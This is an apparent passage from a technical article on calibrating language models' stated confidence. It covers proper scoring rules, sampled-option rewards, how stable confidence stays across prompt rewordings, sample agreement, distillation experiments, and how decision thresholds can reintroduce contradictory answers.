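The ten questions show why this works. "Yes" is right 70% of the time. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 90%, a sampled "yes" earns −0.2 on average and a sampled "no" earns +0.2, so training lowers the probability of "yes". If the model gives it 52%, the average rewards are +0.18 for "yes" and −0.18 for "no", so training raises the probability. At 70%, both rewards average zero, and training no longer pushes the probability up or down on average. The program must treat the reward as a fixed number when it computes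 the update. If it also differentiated the *pₐ* inside the reward, the model would settle at 60%.

When the developer knows the right option for every training question, Antunes and colleagues recommend optimizing a proper score directly, because this has the same optimum and avoids sampling noise. Direct training doesn't guarantee good calibration either. In *SanSi*, Gan, Lee and Kang (2026) trained a model on the logarithmic and Brier scores together and let it process each question up to eight times before giving probabilities. Between the third pass and the eighth, accuracy rose from 70.4% to 72.0%, but calibration error also rose, from 0.082 to 0.093, as the model became more confident in answers that had already settled.

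Training with the sampled-option reward produces the matching model. Whether users then receive conflicting answers depends only on what the product displays. If it displays the probabilities, every user sees 70% and 30%. If it draws one option for each user, the contradictions remain, in the proportions that the Brier score favors.

### Whether stated confidence is stable

Stating a probability helps only if the model states nearly the same one each time. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, using 99 trivia questions and two models, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. They kept each model's answer fixed and asked for its confidence in three equivalent ways, including asking for the chance that the answer was wrong. Switching from the first wording to either of the others changed the stated confidence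 by an average of 4.3 to 8.4 percentage points and moved 4% to 9% of answers across an 80% confidence threshold. Without repeats of the same prompt, we can't tell how much of the change in Sonnet's confidence was ordinary variation between samples. DeepSeek ran at temperature zero, so its changes are more likely to come from the wording.

Other tests of small models found larger problems. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), cues about attitude in the prompt consistently raised stated confidence and weakened its link to the model's internal probabilities. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that models often claimed high confidence when their accuracy was low and their token probabilities were spread out. With one paraphrase, Mistral-7B almost stopped giving readable confidences on three of five datasets. *Measurement Validity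 and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared formats for stating confidence, including a number from 0 to 100 and a choice to answer or pass with a penalty for mistakes. It concluded that stated confidence isn't a stable property of a model.

Steady confidence can also be uninformative. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated a method that bases its confidence on how hard each question is and ignores the answer. Its calibration error was only 0.01, yet it assigned the same confidence to contradictory answers to the same question, like the model that is always 58% confident. They also tested ten real methods for estimating confidence on 11 language models. Most gave similar values for equivalent prompts and equivalent answers but had trouble distinguishing answers with different meanings. A tester therefore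 has to check both that confidence stays the same when only the wording changes and that it changes when the meaning of the answer changes.

### Agreement among samples

Instead of asking a model how confident it is, a user can draw several samples and count how many agree. This can reveal some errors, but not those the model makes every time. In the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, three further samples all repeated the original answer for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight.

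Agreement among samples still adds information to a model's stated confidence. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) tested three reasoning models on 17 tasks. It measured how often a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one, where 50% is chance. In mathematics, stated confidence from one sample scored 71%, and agreement among eight samples scored 79%. The average of the two scored 84% with only two samples. Meyer and colleagues found no reliable gain from a similar average, but each model made only eight or nine errors, so their study was unlikely to detect one.

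A developer might try to train a model to state, in a single reply, the uncertainty that repeated sampling reveals. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, sampled ten answers per question from Gemma 3 4B and trained it to state a confidence based on how many were right. The planned experiment failed because it kept only questions whose most common answer was right, so nearly all the training examples said 95% and the model never learned when to be unsure. A later version included the other questions, and stated confidence became better at separating right answers from wrong ones, rising from 55% to 77% on the same measure. But the model almost always said either 5% or 95%. It was right 22% of the time when it said 5% and 77% of the time when it said 95%. Its accuracy also fell by 7.5 points. Such a model still overstates its certainty, and a small change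 that flips its confidence from 5% to 95% would reverse its message.

### When probabilities contradict each other

Two probabilities for the same event conflict if they differ when the users supplied the same evidence. By the averaging identity, two reports on a yes-or-no question that differ by *d* have an average Brier score *d*²/2 worse than that of their mean. A shift of 8.4 percentage points worsens the score by less than 0.004, and a shift of 20 points worsens it by 0.02. The matching model's plain answers lose 0.42 in the same way, so stating probabilities avoids most of the loss from contradictory answers, even if the probabilities are somewhat unstable. But a model that tells one user 95% and another 5% is covering again, with extreme probabilities in place of "yes" and "no", and it loses almost as much as one that gives plain answers.

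Small differences between stated probabilities matter more when someone uses them to make a decision. If a clinic acts on any diagnosis above 80%, it will treat a patient whose diagnosis the model puts at 82% but not an identical patient at 78%. A threshold can therefore bring back the contradiction that stating probabilities had almost removed.

The design of a model can rule out some of these shifts. Antunes and colleagues built one that processes the options of a question separately before comparing them, so their order can't affect the result. Shuffling the options of 905 questions changed none of its probabilities by more than two in a million, whereas an ordinary language model changed its answer to 41% of the questions. The design protects only against changes in order, so a remark added to the facts of the case could still change the probabilities. Training on a proper score for each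 report, as Gao and colleagues did, penalizes such shifts if the training prompts include the same question with different remarks and from different users.
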